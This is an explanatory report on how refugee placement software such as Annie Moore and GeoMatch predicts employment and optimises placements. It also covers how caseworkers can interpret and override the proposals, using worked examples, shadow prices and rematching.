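# Explaining a refugee placement algorithm so that caseworkers can override it

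## How refugees are placed, and what is left to the caseworker

Refugee resettlement is the permanent move of refugees from a country of temporary asylum to another country that has agreed to admit them. Someone in the receiving country then chooses the town or region where each family will start. *Placement Optimization in Refugee Resettlement* (Trapp, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2018) cites several studies that link this first placement to refugees' later employment, education and welfare. Since 2018 a handful of agencies and governments have used software for part of this work. Most of these programs use past records to predict where a family's members are most likely to find a job, weigh that against the places available, and propose a location. A staff member accepts the proposal or sends the family somewhere else.

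This report uses "caseworker", the plainer word, for the person agencies usually call a placement officer. A case is a family or single person that staff place as a unit. A location is whatever receives the case: a local office in the United States, a canton in Switzerland, or a municipality or region elsewhere.

### From clearance to a local office

For decades, the United States resettled more refugees than any other country, and most of the research on placement software describes the US system as it ran until early 2025. Families applied from abroad, typically from refugee camps, and government security and medical checks could take eighteen months or more. National non-profits called resettlement agencies then took over. Each agency had its own network of local offices, or "affiliates". There were nine agencies when Trapp and colleagues wrote and ten by 2024.

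The agencies divided the cleared cases among themselves at weekly or fortnightly meetings. Bansak and Paulson's *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) describes a formula, set in advance, that fixed each agency's share. Within those shares, according to Trapp and colleagues, staff took turns picking cases from a common pool. An agency had to send a case with "US ties", meaning relatives or close friends in the country, to the office nearest those people. Only the other families, called free cases, could go anywhere in the network, and they had no relatives to fall back on if the placement went badly. The caseworker's discretion, and any software meant to guide it, therefore covered roughly a third of the pool.

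The State Department approved a yearly capacity for each office, counted in people rather than cases, so a family of six used six places. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the limit applied to refugees *arriving* in a fiscal year, which runs from October to September, and that arrival usually came months after the placement decision. A caseworker placing a family in July might be using this year's capacity or next year's, depending on an arrival date that the State Department had only estimated. An office could exceed its approved number by up to 10% without new permission, and agencies tried to fill at least 90% of it.

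After arrival, the local office provided services for 90 days, and a family that moved away sooner could lose them. The government then assessed each agency on how many refugees had found work by the end of that period. Employment at 90 days was the only outcome anyone systematically recorded, which is the main reason the American tools predict it rather than, say, health or schooling.

In Switzerland and the Netherlands, government bodies place refugees directly, without agencies dividing up the cases. The Swiss State Secretariat for Migration assigns refugees to cantons, using software that aims at employment over three years. The Dutch Central Agency for the Reception of Asylum Seekers (COA) looks after people during the asylum procedure and then places them in a local community. The family is therefore already in the country and can answer questions before its placement is decided, whereas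 an American caseworker usually had only a file. Reception capacity limits placement in Europe too. *Dynamic Matching with Post-allocation Service and its Application to Refugee Resettlement* (Bansak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) mentions Swiss localities that suspended new placements because their reception facilities were overloaded.

### Matching by hand

Before the software, an American placement officer with a free case looked at its nationality, family structure and medical needs and asked local offices whether they could take it. *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (2019) describes the usual last step: among the offices that said yes, the officer favoured the one that had filled the smallest share of its yearly capacity. Staff did not systematically try to place people where they would find work. The software is designed to do that, which may be the only reason a proposal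 looks strange to an experienced caseworker.

The best-described routine is that of Global Refuge, formerly Lutheran Immigration and Refugee Service (LIRS), an agency with offices in more than 50 cities. According to Immigration Policy Lab's *Streamlining Refugee Resettlement*, a group of staff met weekly to go through new cases with several spreadsheets open. Binders listed what each office could offer, such as the languages its staff spoke. When an office added or dropped a language, one employee printed new pages for every member of the team, everyone swapped out the old ones, and "someone would have to remember to update the charts", as the programme officer Mia Thiam put it. Staff also kept a running tally of recent placements to avoid overwhelming any one office.

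HIAS, founded as the Hebrew Immigrant Aid Society, was smaller, with about 5% of the country's refugees and some 20 local offices, but its records for 2010 to 2017 still list 133 languages and at least 31 types of medical condition. Trapp and colleagues found three faults in its manual process. Staff could not remember every office's services, they had no practical way to estimate how a family would fare in each place, and they placed cases one at a time, when considering the whole week's arrivals together might have produced a better arrangement.

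The same researchers counted how often the 2017 placements broke a compatibility rule, for example by sending a family to an office without support in its language. In that year's data, which covered 329 cases, they found 38 breaches, 26 of them over language. Some were surely oversights that software would prevent. Others may have been sensible exceptions, made by someone who knew of a volunteer interpreter or had phoned the office first. The count doesn't distinguish between the two, and anyone who judges overrides from records alone will have the same problem.

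### The systems and who still uses them

HIAS was the first agency to get a tool built for placing refugees. Researchers from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Oxford and Lund worked with its staff from early 2017, and HIAS began using the first version in May 2018. They named it Annie Moore, after the first immigrant on record at Ellis Island. A later version, described by Ahani and colleagues, also accounts for families likely to arrive later in the year.

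GeoMatch comes from the Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich. Global Compact on Refugees' *GeoMatch* dates the Swiss pilot to 2020 and reports that officers had placed more than 1,000 families in cantons with the tool's help. Global Refuge began using it in April 2023, at first only for refugees without US ties (Immigration Policy Lab, *Harnessing AI For Refugee Placement*), and staff soon used it for over 1,600 people. That first version checked needs against services and balanced the numbers across offices. Employment recommendations were still planned, so a caseworker who rejected an early proposal was not rejecting a forecast about jobs. In the Netherlands, COA started its GeoMatch project in 2021 and a trial in 2025.

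Two German projects instead compare what people need with what municipalities say they offer. For Match'In, advisers in reception centres interviewed asylum seekers, and more than 20 municipalities in four states filled in profiles. State officials then received the program's suggestions on how well each municipality suited each person. The prototype ran until autumn 2024, according to *Algorithm helps to improve allocation of asylum seekers to municipalities* from FAU, which led the project with the University of Hildesheim. Re:Match placed 137 Ukrainians in German municipalities over two rounds in 2023 and 2024, and gave weight to their preferences. According to Berlin Governance Platform's *Re:Match*, the families themselves could turn down the match, which the European rules on temporary protection for Ukrainians made possible. In the other systems, staff have the formal power to reject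 a proposal.

Political decisions disrupted the American deployments. In January 2025 President Trump suspended the refugee programme by executive order. Documented's *U.S. Dept. of State Ends Historical Agreement with Resettlement Agencies* (2025) reported that the State Department ended its agreements with all ten agencies in late February. HIAS fired or furloughed more than 100 people in its US office, about 40% of its staff worldwide according to JNS's *HIAS fires, furloughs 40% of staff due to Trump cuts*. National Immigration Forum's *Reshaping Refuge* (updated March 2026) adds that two agencies have left resettlement and that responsibility for the first 90 days of support has moved from the State Department to the health department's refugee office. In March 2026 a federal appeals court let the suspension stand but upheld an order that the government restore the agreements for serving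 refugees already in the country.

Admissions continued, but the people arriving changed. The United States took in more than 100,000 refugees in 2024, according to NOTUS's *Trump Is Deploying Every U.S. Refugee Officer to Just One Country* (2026). For fiscal 2026 the administration set a ceiling of 7,500, later raised it by 10,000, and reserved most of the places for white South Africans. All but five of the refugees admitted that year came from South Africa, according to Walker's *Almost every refugee Trump admitted in 2026 came from one country* (2026). Texas received 2,095 of the year's arrivals and Wisconsin 502, and some of the surviving local offices receive Afrikaners, so placement continues. In September 2026 the administration told Congress it planned to limit admissions to 17,500, again mostly white South Africans, according to ABC News' *Trump administration tells Congress it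 will admit 17,500 white South African refugees* (2026).

Neither HIAS nor Global Refuge seems to have said publicly whether its staff still use the software. Stanford University's *Building Trustworthy AI to Support Migration Decisions*, an undated article, describes the Dutch and Swiss pilots as GeoMatch's current work and mentions an American agency only in the past tense. Most likely, as of late 2026, caseworkers in Switzerland and the Netherlands see live proposals and the American tools are dormant or nearly so.

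Even a tool still in use would help less there. The first Annie models were trained on HIAS cases of 33 nationalities, which the researchers grouped into four regions of origin, so an Afrikaner from Pretoria and a Congolese family from a camp would both count as "Africa". Optimisation also helps only when good places are scarce. In a simulation of fiscal 2018, when arrivals were 46% of the announced capacity, Ahani and colleagues found that a simple method that ignored later arrivals did almost as well as the best possible matching.

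### Four ways to intervene

Strictly speaking, an override is a decision by staff to send a case somewhere other than where the software proposed. HIAS staff had full discretion to do this, and GeoMatch's users may accept, modify or disregard its proposals. But a caseworker who thinks a proposal is wrong can often do something better than overrule it. Annie, whose screens the researchers document in detail, allows four kinds of intervention.

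*Changing the placement* is the actual override. The caseworker drags a family's tile from one office to another, and a lock keeps the family there. The program can then match the other cases again using the remaining capacity, which may move other families.

*Correcting a fact about the family* leaves the decision to the algorithm but gives it better data. If the State Department's estimated arrival date looks wrong, staff can assign the case to a different year, so that it counts against that year's capacity. They can also link two cases, such as adult siblings travelling separately, so that both go to the same office. Some facts, however, have no field in the program. Trapp and colleagues hoped that later versions would use free-text notes, such as one saying that someone needs wheelchair access. Until a program can do that, a caseworker who reads such a note has to move the family by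 hand.

*Changing a capacity or a compatibility rule* affects every case that might go to the location. Late in the year, staff may raise an office's limit because they expect the government to approve more places, or they may overrule an incompatibility when every suitable office is full. They can also switch off whole classes of rules, on language, nationality, single parents or large families, but this is crude. When Trapp and colleagues rematched the 2017 arrivals with those rules off, the new placements broke the rules for about a quarter of refugees, roughly twice the rate of the manual placements, and the gain in predicted employment was small.

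*Changing the forecast of arrivals* has the widest effect, because the number of people still to come determines how freely the program should fill the most sought-after places now. HIAS had reason to distrust the official number in fiscal 2017. It expected a harsher climate for resettlement right after the November 2016 election and knew in January of concrete plans to cut admissions, but the government did not revise the capacities until March. Arrivals ended at 65% of the original figure. In a simulation by Ahani and colleagues, an algorithm using the original figure reached 95% of the employment possible with perfect foresight, and one that received the late revision reached 97%. They concluded that staff should be able to enter their own estimate, and Annie has a separate screen for this.

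Choosing the wrong remedy causes problems of its own. If a family's arrival year is wrong and a caseworker responds by moving the family to another office, that fixes the one placement, but the program still counts the family against the wrong year's capacity. If a caseworker raises an office's capacity to make room for one deserving case, the program may send other families there too.

To choose well among these, or to leave the proposal alone, a caseworker must be able to answer three questions. The first is why the program chose this location, because a high chance of work there, a full office elsewhere and a language rule call for different responses. The second is what information the system lacks. Staff at one American agency tracked recent placements in their own spreadsheet because GeoMatch did not show them, until the developers found out and added the numbers to the screen. The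 third is who else a change would affect. Intuition helps least with this question, because many of the families concerned have not yet reached the agency's list. When Ahani and colleagues redesigned Annie, they worried that if the screen showed only how likely each family was to find work if placed with each office, staff making overrides would tend to fill the best offices early, at the expense of people arriving later in the year.

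## How a proposal is calculated

Annie and GeoMatch both work in two stages. A statistical model first estimates each person's chance of finding work in each location. A second program, the optimiser, uses those estimates to assign the cases jointly. An odd-looking proposal can come from either stage. If the estimate looks doubtful, the caseworker should question it. If the estimate looks right but the family still isn't going to its best location, another family probably gains more from that place.

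### Scoring each person in each location

The model learns from records of refugees whom staff placed in earlier years. Each record gives some personal details, the location, and whether the person had a job by a set date. The records can't show how the same person would have done elsewhere, so the model estimates this by comparing refugees placed in different locations. If English speakers did much better than other refugees at one office and hardly better at another, the model raises a new English speaker's predicted chance of having a job more at the first office.

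For Annie, Trapp and colleagues tried two kinds of model on 2,486 refugees who arrived between 2010 and 2016. LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator) is a form of regression that gives each characteristic a weight, adds weights that apply only in particular offices, and converts the sum into a probability. With so many possible weights and so few people, an ordinary regression would pick up many chance patterns in the data. LASSO penalises every weight that differs from zero, so many weights become zero and the stronger patterns remain.

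The other kind, gradient boosted trees, starts with a small decision tree that sorts people by a few simple questions. It then adds a second tree to correct the first one's errors, and repeats this many times. Boosted trees can pick up combinations of characteristics that no researcher specified. The two methods predicted about equally well, and the researchers used LASSO for their main results.

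GeoMatch uses boosted trees. In *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) describe the Dutch version from documents they obtained through freedom-of-information requests, including 104 pages of technical documentation from the developers. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, each of the country's 35 labour market regions has its own model. The register lists two targets, finding a job within a year of moving into housing and the level of taxable income. The technical documentation defines the outcome more simply, as any employment in that year.

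Whichever method the developers choose, the result is a grid with a row for each person, a column for each location and a probability in every cell.

### From people to a case

Since families stay together, the software combines the members' chances of finding work into a single employment score for the case. Suppose two adults have chances of 0.40 and 0.20 in some location. Annie adds the two and gets 0.60, the expected number of family members who find work. Dutch GeoMatch instead estimates the chance that *at least one* of them does. The chance that neither finds work is 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48, so the score is 0.52. (This treats the two outcomes as independent. If both adults would depend on the same employer, the true figure is lower.) *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* uses a third method in its American simulations, averaging the chances of working-age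 members, which gives 0.30 here.

A caseworker therefore can't interpret a score without knowing the rule used to calculate it. Annie's score can exceed 1 for a large family, so it can't be read as a probability. The rule can also change which location scores highest. Suppose two adults' chances of finding work are 0.50 and 0.05 in one town, and 0.30 and 0.28 in another. Under the sum rule, the second town scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.55. Under the at-least-one rule, the first town scores higher, by about 0.53 to 0.50, although the second adult has almost no prospect of work there.

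Alajak and colleagues object to the at-least-one rule for roughly this reason. Being male strongly influences the Dutch predictions, and they argue that a family-level score lets this disparity affect where the whole household is placed, whatever the woman's position in it. The invented towns show how that could happen, because the score barely falls when one adult's chances drop sharply, provided the other's are good. A caseworker who knows that both adults intend to work has a reason to look at the individual figures, if the system shows them.

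The rule for combining a family's scores seems to matter less for an agency's totals. Trapp and colleagues matched the 2017 arrivals using the sum, the average, the highest and the lowest score in each family, then judged each set of placements by the other rules. The losses were usually a few percent, but reached 17% in one scenario when placements were judged by each family's lowest score. Small losses in the total don't rule out large differences for individual families, because two very different sets of placements can have nearly the same total.

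### Matching the cases to the places

The optimiser now has one score for every case in every location. Trapp and colleagues state its task as an integer program, which is a maximisation problem whose answers must be whole numbers. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i}\sum_{\ell} u_{i\ell}\, x_{i\ell}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\ell} x_{i\ell} \le 1 \quad \text{for every case } i$$

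$$\underline{c}_{\ell k} \;\le\; \sum_{i} s_{ik}\, x_{i\ell} \;\le\; \overline{c}_{\ell k} \quad \text{for every location } \ell \text{ and service } k$$

$$x_{i\ell} \le a_{i\ell}, \qquad x_{i\ell} \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $u_{i\ell}$ is the employment score of case $i$ in location $\ell$. The decision $x_{i\ell}$ equals 1 if the case goes there and 0 if it doesn't. The first line adds up the scores of all the placements, and the program looks for the arrangement with the highest total.

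The remaining lines limit the arrangements the program may consider. Each case can go to at most one location. The families placed in a location can't together need more of any service than it has, where $s_{ik}$ is the amount of service $k$ that case $i$ needs and $\overline{c}_{\ell k}$ is the location's limit. The main "service" is the number of people the office can take, but the same line can also cover school seats, housing or places in English classes. The lower limit $\underline{c}_{\ell k}$ lets an agency guarantee every office a minimum number of arrivals. The value $a_{i\ell}$ is 1 if the location can support the family and 0 if it can't, for instance because nobody there speaks the family's language. Since $x_{i\ell}$ must be 0 or 1, the program can't split a family between two towns.

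"At most one location" also means that the program may leave a case with no proposal if every suitable office is full. Staff then have to place it by hand.

In 2017, HIAS had 329 cases and 20 offices. The number of possible arrangements has more than 400 digits, which is too many to try one by one. Standard optimisation software can rule out most of them without checking each, and it found the best matching for that year in under 30 seconds on a laptop.

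An agency may still dislike the matching with the highest total score. A single man with a score of 0.50 uses one place, while a family of five with a score of 0.60 uses five, so the optimiser tends to fill the strongest offices with single people. In the 2017 data it sent many of them to three offices, leaving larger families for the others. Trapp and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring a minimum average family size at each office. A minimum of 2.5, close to the actual average, worked well. With a minimum of 3, the program left about 80 cases unplaced, and it found no solution when each office also had to receive a minimum number of people.

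### Three cases and three places

An invented example is small enough to check by hand. Locations A, B and C have one place each, and every case needs one place. The employment scores are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Case 2 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Case 3 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

There are six ways to fill the places:

| Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
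| A (0.60) | B (0.25) | C (0.30) | 1.15 |
| A (0.60) | C (0.20) | B (0.35) | 1.15 |
| **B (0.50)** | **A (0.55)** | **C (0.30)** | **1.35** |
| B (0.50) | C (0.20) | A (0.40) | 1.10 |
| C (0.30) | A (0.55) | B (0.35) | 1.20 |
| C (0.30) | B (0.25) | A (0.40) | 0.95 |

The best matching sends case 1 to B, although case 1 scores higher in A and no other case has a higher score there. Case 1 goes to B because its score is only 0.10 lower there than in A, while case 2's score would be 0.30 lower. Case 3 goes to C, its worst location, because it loses the least by going there.

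As long as there is a place for everyone, the optimiser's choice depends only on how each family's scores differ between locations, so a family's general level of employability has no effect on the matching. If all three of case 3's scores were 0.10 lower, every total in the second table would fall by 0.10 and the best matching would stay the same.

Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* (status holders are people with a residence permit) quotes Kinan Alajak as saying that GeoMatch gives a region to another refugee if that person has even a slightly higher chance of earning more there. A program that maximises a total doesn't work that way, as cases 1 and 2 show, but Alajak is right that it doesn't look for the best location for each refugee. The worry behind his remark, that people with poor prospects end up in poor locations, still applies,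 for a different reason. Someone whose chances are low everywhere usually has small differences between locations too. In a logistic regression like Annie's, a location that doubles the odds of finding work raises one person's chance from 0.40 to 0.57 and another's from 0.05 to just under 0.10, so the optimiser will give the place to the first person. Whether that is fair depends on whether maximising total employment is the right goal, which a more accurate model wouldn't settle.

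### Holding places back for later arrivals

In practice, the three cases arrive at different times. The first version of Annie found the best match for each week's cases without accounting for later arrivals, which researchers call a greedy method. If the three cases arrive one at a time, in order, case 1 goes to A, its best location. Case 2 goes to B, the better of the two that remain, and case 3 goes to C. The total is 1.15, about 85% of the maximum. Compared with the best possible assignment, case 1 gains 0.10 and case 2 loses 0.30.

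The waste occurs because many families have their highest score at the same office. Ahani and colleagues found this for a large share of cases in HIAS's data, though the margins over other offices varied widely. A greedy program fills that office early in the year, partly with families who would have done nearly as well elsewhere.

The remedy is to count what remains for others. Suppose case 1 arrives today and the agency forecasts that cases 2 and 3 will follow. For each possible location, the program adds case 1's own score to the best total that the later cases could still reach:

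| Case 1 goes to | Its own score | Best total for cases 2 and 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.20 |

The answer is B again, as it must be when the forecast is exactly right. Ahani and colleagues write the general rule as choosing the location $\ell$ that maximises

$$u_{i\ell} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Opt}(\text{later cases},\; c - s_i e_\ell)\big]$$

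where $\mathrm{Opt}$ is the best total for the later cases, and $c - s_i e_\ell$ is the capacity left once case $i$, with its $s_i$ members, has taken its places in $\ell$. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over possible futures, since nobody knows who will come.

To build these futures, the current version of Annie draws cases at random from the previous six months until it has enough for the rest of the fiscal year. It works out the best matching for that imaginary group, then repeats the process several times. From the results it calculates the value of a place in each office, which it subtracts from each waiting family's score for that office. The whole calculation takes a few seconds.

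The GeoMatch team's method, which Switzerland has piloted, also generates imaginary later arrivals but uses them differently. It adds today's case to an imaginary group, finds the best matching for the whole group, and records where today's case goes. It repeats this with new groups, ten times in the published simulations, and proposes the location that came up most often. The developers chose this approach partly because it is easy to explain: "in most of the futures we tried, the best plan sent this family to B."

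Counting votes ignores the size of each win. Suppose A wins by 0.01 in six of ten futures, and B wins by 0.20 in the other four. A wins the vote, though B is better on average. *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* acknowledges this limitation and reports that its method performed about as well as Annie's on the researchers' data. Caseworkers should still not take a lopsided vote as a sign that the runner-up would be much worse.

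### What looking ahead is worth

Ahani and colleagues replayed HIAS's arrivals for fiscal years 2014 to 2019 and compared the number of refugees predicted to be in work under each method with the number under the best matching possible in hindsight. The forward-looking method reached more than 98% of the best total in every year. The greedy method reached about 90%, except in 2018, when places were plentiful. In the other years, it fell short by between 50 and 100 refugees.

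The loss fell mainly on families who arrived late. During the first quarter of arrivals, the greedy program's placements scored higher than the best matching's. But by the time half the refugees had arrived, it had only about a fifth of the valuable capacity left (22% in 2016 and 17% in 2019, weighting each place by its usefulness), so later families got worse placements. HIAS's staff had avoided this by filling the good offices at a fairly steady pace, but they were less successful at choosing which families to send there.

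These runs gave the forward-looking program the true number of arrivals, which no agency knows in advance. When the researchers used the government's announced capacities instead, the program usually kept a clear lead but could run out of good places. In 2016 it assigned places based on about 3,770 expected refugees, but 4,150 came. The best offices were full by the time the expected number had arrived, and scores dropped sharply for everyone who came later. The simulations also assume that the employment scores are correct, so they test only how well a program uses them. A flaw in the scores would affect every method and would not show up in the comparison.

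It is less certain how well past arrivals predict future ones, though at HIAS they were a good guide. Replacing the real sequence of arrivals with a random draw from the same year, which makes the future resemble the past by construction, raised the result by only about half a percentage point. Drawing the imaginary cases from the last three years instead of the last six months did not make the result worse.

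The GeoMatch researchers' simulation, on 2016 arrivals at LIRS, had worse results. Their method reached 95% of the best total, compared with 81% for the greedy one. Shuffling the arrival dates raised the 95% to 99.5%, so changes over time in who arrived had lowered the result by several points. One likely reason is that the researchers drew their imaginary cases from the whole of 2015, while Annie kept refreshing its sample.

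Families with US ties complicate the calculation further because they use up places in the only office open to them. Bansak and colleagues show that at one office of the American agency they worked with, the share of all arrivals with such ties rose by 55% between 2014 and 2015. A program that relied on 2014 arrivals to plan for 2015 would have given too many of that office's places to other families. They propose a method that uses no data from earlier years and adjusts the value it assigns to each office's places as each case arrives. It did better than the existing methods on the agency's records, but the agency had not adopted it.

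### GeoMatch's employment impact score

GeoMatch combines some of these considerations in a single number. Stanford Impact Labs' *Open Question* presents this "impact score" as a ranking of locations by how likely the refugee is to succeed there. The Dutch technical documentation, as Alajak and colleagues report it, describes a broader "employment impact score" that combines the family's chance of finding work in the region, the effect of the placement on later refugees, and whether the region is already too full or too empty.

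On this definition, the score is not the family's chance of finding work, though a caseworker could easily mistake it for that. In the three-case example, B would rank above A for case 1, even though the family is more likely to find work in A (0.60) than in B (0.50). A caseworker who misread the score could wrongly tell the family that B offered its best chance of a job.

The third ingredient, fullness, deals with uneven workloads, a side effect of optimisation. Refugees with similar backgrounds often arrive around the same time because the same crisis drives them out, and an optimiser tends to send them to the same place. Local staff can't move between towns to follow them. In the LIRS simulation, which counted one arrival per period, the average location was idle for 212 of the 1,175 periods and had about 15 cases waiting when it was busy. Even the best matching in hindsight left workloads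 uneven, so a better forecast wouldn't have solved the problem.

Alajak and colleagues list the ingredients of the Dutch score without a formula, but the GeoMatch researchers have published one for a balancing method of this kind. It lowers the score of today's case in each location according to how long the case would have to wait for attention:

$$\tilde{u}_{i\ell} = u_{i\ell} - \gamma\, W_{\ell}$$

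$W_\ell$ is the wait, measured in further arrivals, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number the agency picks to set how much waiting matters. For example, if an office can settle one case for every ten that arrive nationally and still has two to deal with, a new case would wait through 19 further arrivals. With $\gamma$ at 0.005, the value in the published example, that wait lowers the office's score by 0.095, so a family's score of 0.45 there becomes 0.355.

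At that setting, the average location was idle for 51 periods instead of 212, and fewer than two cases were waiting when it was busy. Predicted employment fell by only 2%. Balance also helps when fewer refugees come than planned, because no office has filled up early while others stand empty. In the Netherlands, where a 2024 law obliges municipalities to share the reception of asylum seekers, the developers added a limit that keeps the numbers even over time. Alajak and colleagues suspect that this requirement shaped the design more than the goal of finding each refugee the best region did.

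Balancing can change a proposal for reasons unrelated to the family. In case 1, if a backlog in B lowers B's score by more than 0.15, the program will propose C, where the family's chance of work is only 0.30. A month later, once the backlog has cleared, it might propose B for an identical family.

To measure how much a placement depends on timing, the researchers replayed the last 500 arrivals of 2016 a hundred times in random order. Only the order of arrival and the simulated futures changed between runs, while each family and its employment scores stayed the same. Without balancing, a typical case went to its most frequent location in just under half of the runs and to about eight locations overall. With balancing, the most frequent location accounted for less than 40% of the runs, and the number of locations rose to about 13.

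## Explaining why a family was matched to one place and not another

In the three-case example, the program proposes B for case 1, although the family's score is higher in A. If case 2 withdraws, the best matching for the two remaining cases places case 1 in A and case 3 in B, for a total of 0.95. The proposal for case 1 changes even though its language, education and employment scores stay the same.

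The family goes to B because case 2 would lose more by giving up A, so an explanation has to mention that other family. A list of facts about the family going to B, such as "two working-age adults, some English, experience in food processing", may help to explain why its score in A is 0.60. But the list would fit both proposals equally well, so it can't explain either of them.

When caseworkers ask why a family was matched to one place, they usually have a particular alternative in mind. An explanation of why the family was matched to one and not the other is called a contrastive explanation. It only has to cover the difference between the two placements, so it is far shorter than an account of how the program matched a whole year's cases.

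### Naming the limit

Some reasons for ruling out an office don't depend on other families. If nobody at an office speaks the family's language, the program can't propose that office, and a caseworker can check this with a phone call. "A is full" needs a more careful explanation, because in a joint matching the program itself gave the place to someone else and could have given it to case 1 instead.

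*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to find which requirements rule out an alternative. The researchers tested it on project schedules and university degree plans, but the method would carry over to placement. The software requires both the user's alternative and a result at least as good as the original. If the alternative is worse, no arrangement can satisfy every requirement. The software then looks for a set of requirements that cannot all be met together, but could be if any one of them were dropped. Researchers call this an irreducible infeasible subsystem.

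In the three-case example, the added requirements are that case 1 goes to A and the total is at least 1.35. Both can't be met while A has only one place. With a second place in A, cases 1 and 2 could go there and case 3 to B, for a total of 1.50. More room in B wouldn't help, because even if it were unlimited, the best total with case 1 in A would be only 1.20. The correct short answer is therefore "because A has only one place", and a caseworker who wants case 1 in A should ask that office whether it can take another family.

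Lera-Leri and colleagues then give a language model a graph showing how the conflicting requirements are connected, and the model uses it to write the explanation. Its explanations contained more of the relevant reasons and fewer errors than those it wrote without the graph. One error they warn about is describing an alternative as impossible when it is only worse. A caseworker who wrongly believes an office can't take a family would have no reason to consider an override.

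A caseworker who knows which limit blocked a placement still doesn't know how much other families would lose if staff made that placement anyway.

### Prices and adjusted scores

One way to measure that loss is to put a price on each place. The price of a place is the employment that other cases can expect to lose when someone uses it up. The research papers call it a shadow price or a potential. Subtracting the price of every place a case would use from its employment score gives an adjusted score:

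$$\text{adjusted score}_{i\ell} = u_{i\ell} - s_i\,p_\ell$$

Here $u_{i\ell}$ is the employment score of case $i$ in location $\ell$, $s_i$ is the number of people in the case, and $p_\ell$ is the price of one place. In the example, prices of 0.25 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C give these adjusted scores:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.35 | **0.40** | 0.30 |
| Case 2 | **0.30** | 0.15 | 0.20 |
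| Case 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | **0.30** |

With the prices subtracted, every case scores highest in the location that the best matching gives it. The prices summarize everything relevant about the other families in one number per location, so a caseworker can check a proposal by reading one row. For case 1, the explanation would be: "This family scores 0.10 higher in A than in B, but a place in A is worth 0.15 more to other families."

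Sending case 1 to A lowers the total by more than 0.05, the gap between case 1's adjusted scores of 0.40 and 0.35. Case 2 would have to leave A to make room, and its adjusted score would fall too. When every place is full, the total equals the sum of the adjusted scores plus the three prices. Cases 2 and 3 already have their best adjusted scores, so they can't make up for what case 1 loses.

A second difficulty is that several sets of prices can support the same matching. Prices of zero for C, 0.05 for B and either 0.15 or 0.35 for A are also valid. With A at 0.15, case 1 has the same adjusted score in A and B. With A at 0.35, B leads by 0.20, even though the families, their scores and the proposals are the same.

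This affects Annie because Ahani and colleagues describe two ways of calculating its prices. The first uses only the later arrivals and takes the highest valid prices. If case 1 arrives alone and the forecast consists of cases 2 and 3, those prices are 0.35, 0.05 and 0, and the gap of 0.20 exactly equals the loss from the override. The second also includes the current family and takes the lowest valid prices, which are 0.15, 0.05 and 0. Case 1 then appears to do equally well in A and B, though sending it to A would still cause a loss of 0.20.

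The researchers recommend the second method because it gave slightly better placements in most of their simulations. They also average the prices over several simulated futures, which makes exact ties unlikely. Still, prices that work well for placing families can give a poor estimate of how much an override would worsen placements overall.

### Forcing the alternative and solving again

It is safer to calculate the effect of an override by putting the family where the caseworker wants it and matching everyone else again. With case 1 in A, the other two cases can reach at most 0.55, so the override lowers the total by 0.20, from 1.35 to 1.15.

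A useful display would show that Case 1 gains 0.10 and the other families lose 0.30, for a net loss of 0.20. If the scores are expected numbers of people in work, as in Annie, five overrides like this one would mean about one fewer person with a job.

The first version of Annie, which Trapp and colleagues describe, already let a caseworker lock the family into the new office, rematch the other families, and compare the new total at the top of the screen with the earlier one.

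The rematching step is essential because the total updates as soon as a tile moves, while the other families are still in their old places. If the program only adds up the scores, moving case 1 into A raises the total to 1.45. This is higher than the total for the best possible matching, because A now holds two cases but has only one place. The total drops to 1.15 only after rematching.

Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable Optimization* that front-line staff need this kind of what-if test more than they need shadow prices. These help the people who build models, they write, but "communicate little to a nurse questioning her shift assignment". They give the example of operating-room schedulers, who may want to fix one operation at the surgeon's preferred time and solve the rest again. The paper is a call for research and reports no experiment with users. The argument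 still seems right for placement. Rematching, unlike a price, shows a caseworker which families moved and where, so the caseworker can judge whether those moves are acceptable.

When some of the affected families have yet to arrive, the program has to compare the two placements across simulated futures. It should use the same futures for both, or chance differences between the simulations could hide the effect of the override. Using prices is faster because one calculation per future covers every office. Checking each office separately for one family, with 20 offices and nine futures, would take 180 matchings. At roughly half a second each on the 2017 laptop that Ahani and colleagues used, this would take about a minute and a half, which is too slow to run every time someone drags a tile but acceptable for a disputed placement.

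### What Annie's screen shows

Annie's original screen showed each family's employment score and the total for the current group. That was enough while the program ignored later arrivals. Suppose case 1 arrives first and alone. When a caseworker moves it from B to A, its score and the total both rise by 0.10. The screen doesn't show the 0.30 that cases 2 and 3 will lose, because they aren't on the list yet. Almost every move to a popular office therefore looks like an improvement. Ahani and colleagues wanted the redesign to reduce the temptation to make such moves.

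In the redesigned version, Annie 2.0, each family's tile still shows its employment score as a number. The tile's background colour shows the adjusted score. It is green when the family's expected employment outweighs the loss to later arrivals and red when the loss is greater. Darker shades mean a larger difference.

When a caseworker picks up a family's tile, the other families' tiles fade. Every office changes from blue to a colour that shows the family's adjusted score there, so the caseworker can compare all the offices at once. An exclamation mark in the corner of an office's tile means the office can't support the family's nationality, language, size or single-parent status. While the family's tile is over an office, its number shows the family's employment score there and its colour shows the adjusted score. When the caseworker drops the tile, the offices turn blue again and the exclamation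 marks disappear.

A strength of this design is that the colours come from the same adjusted scores the program uses to choose placements. Annie 2.0 places each group of new cases so that the sum of these scores is as high as possible. Many explanation tools instead produce a simplified account of the calculation afterwards.

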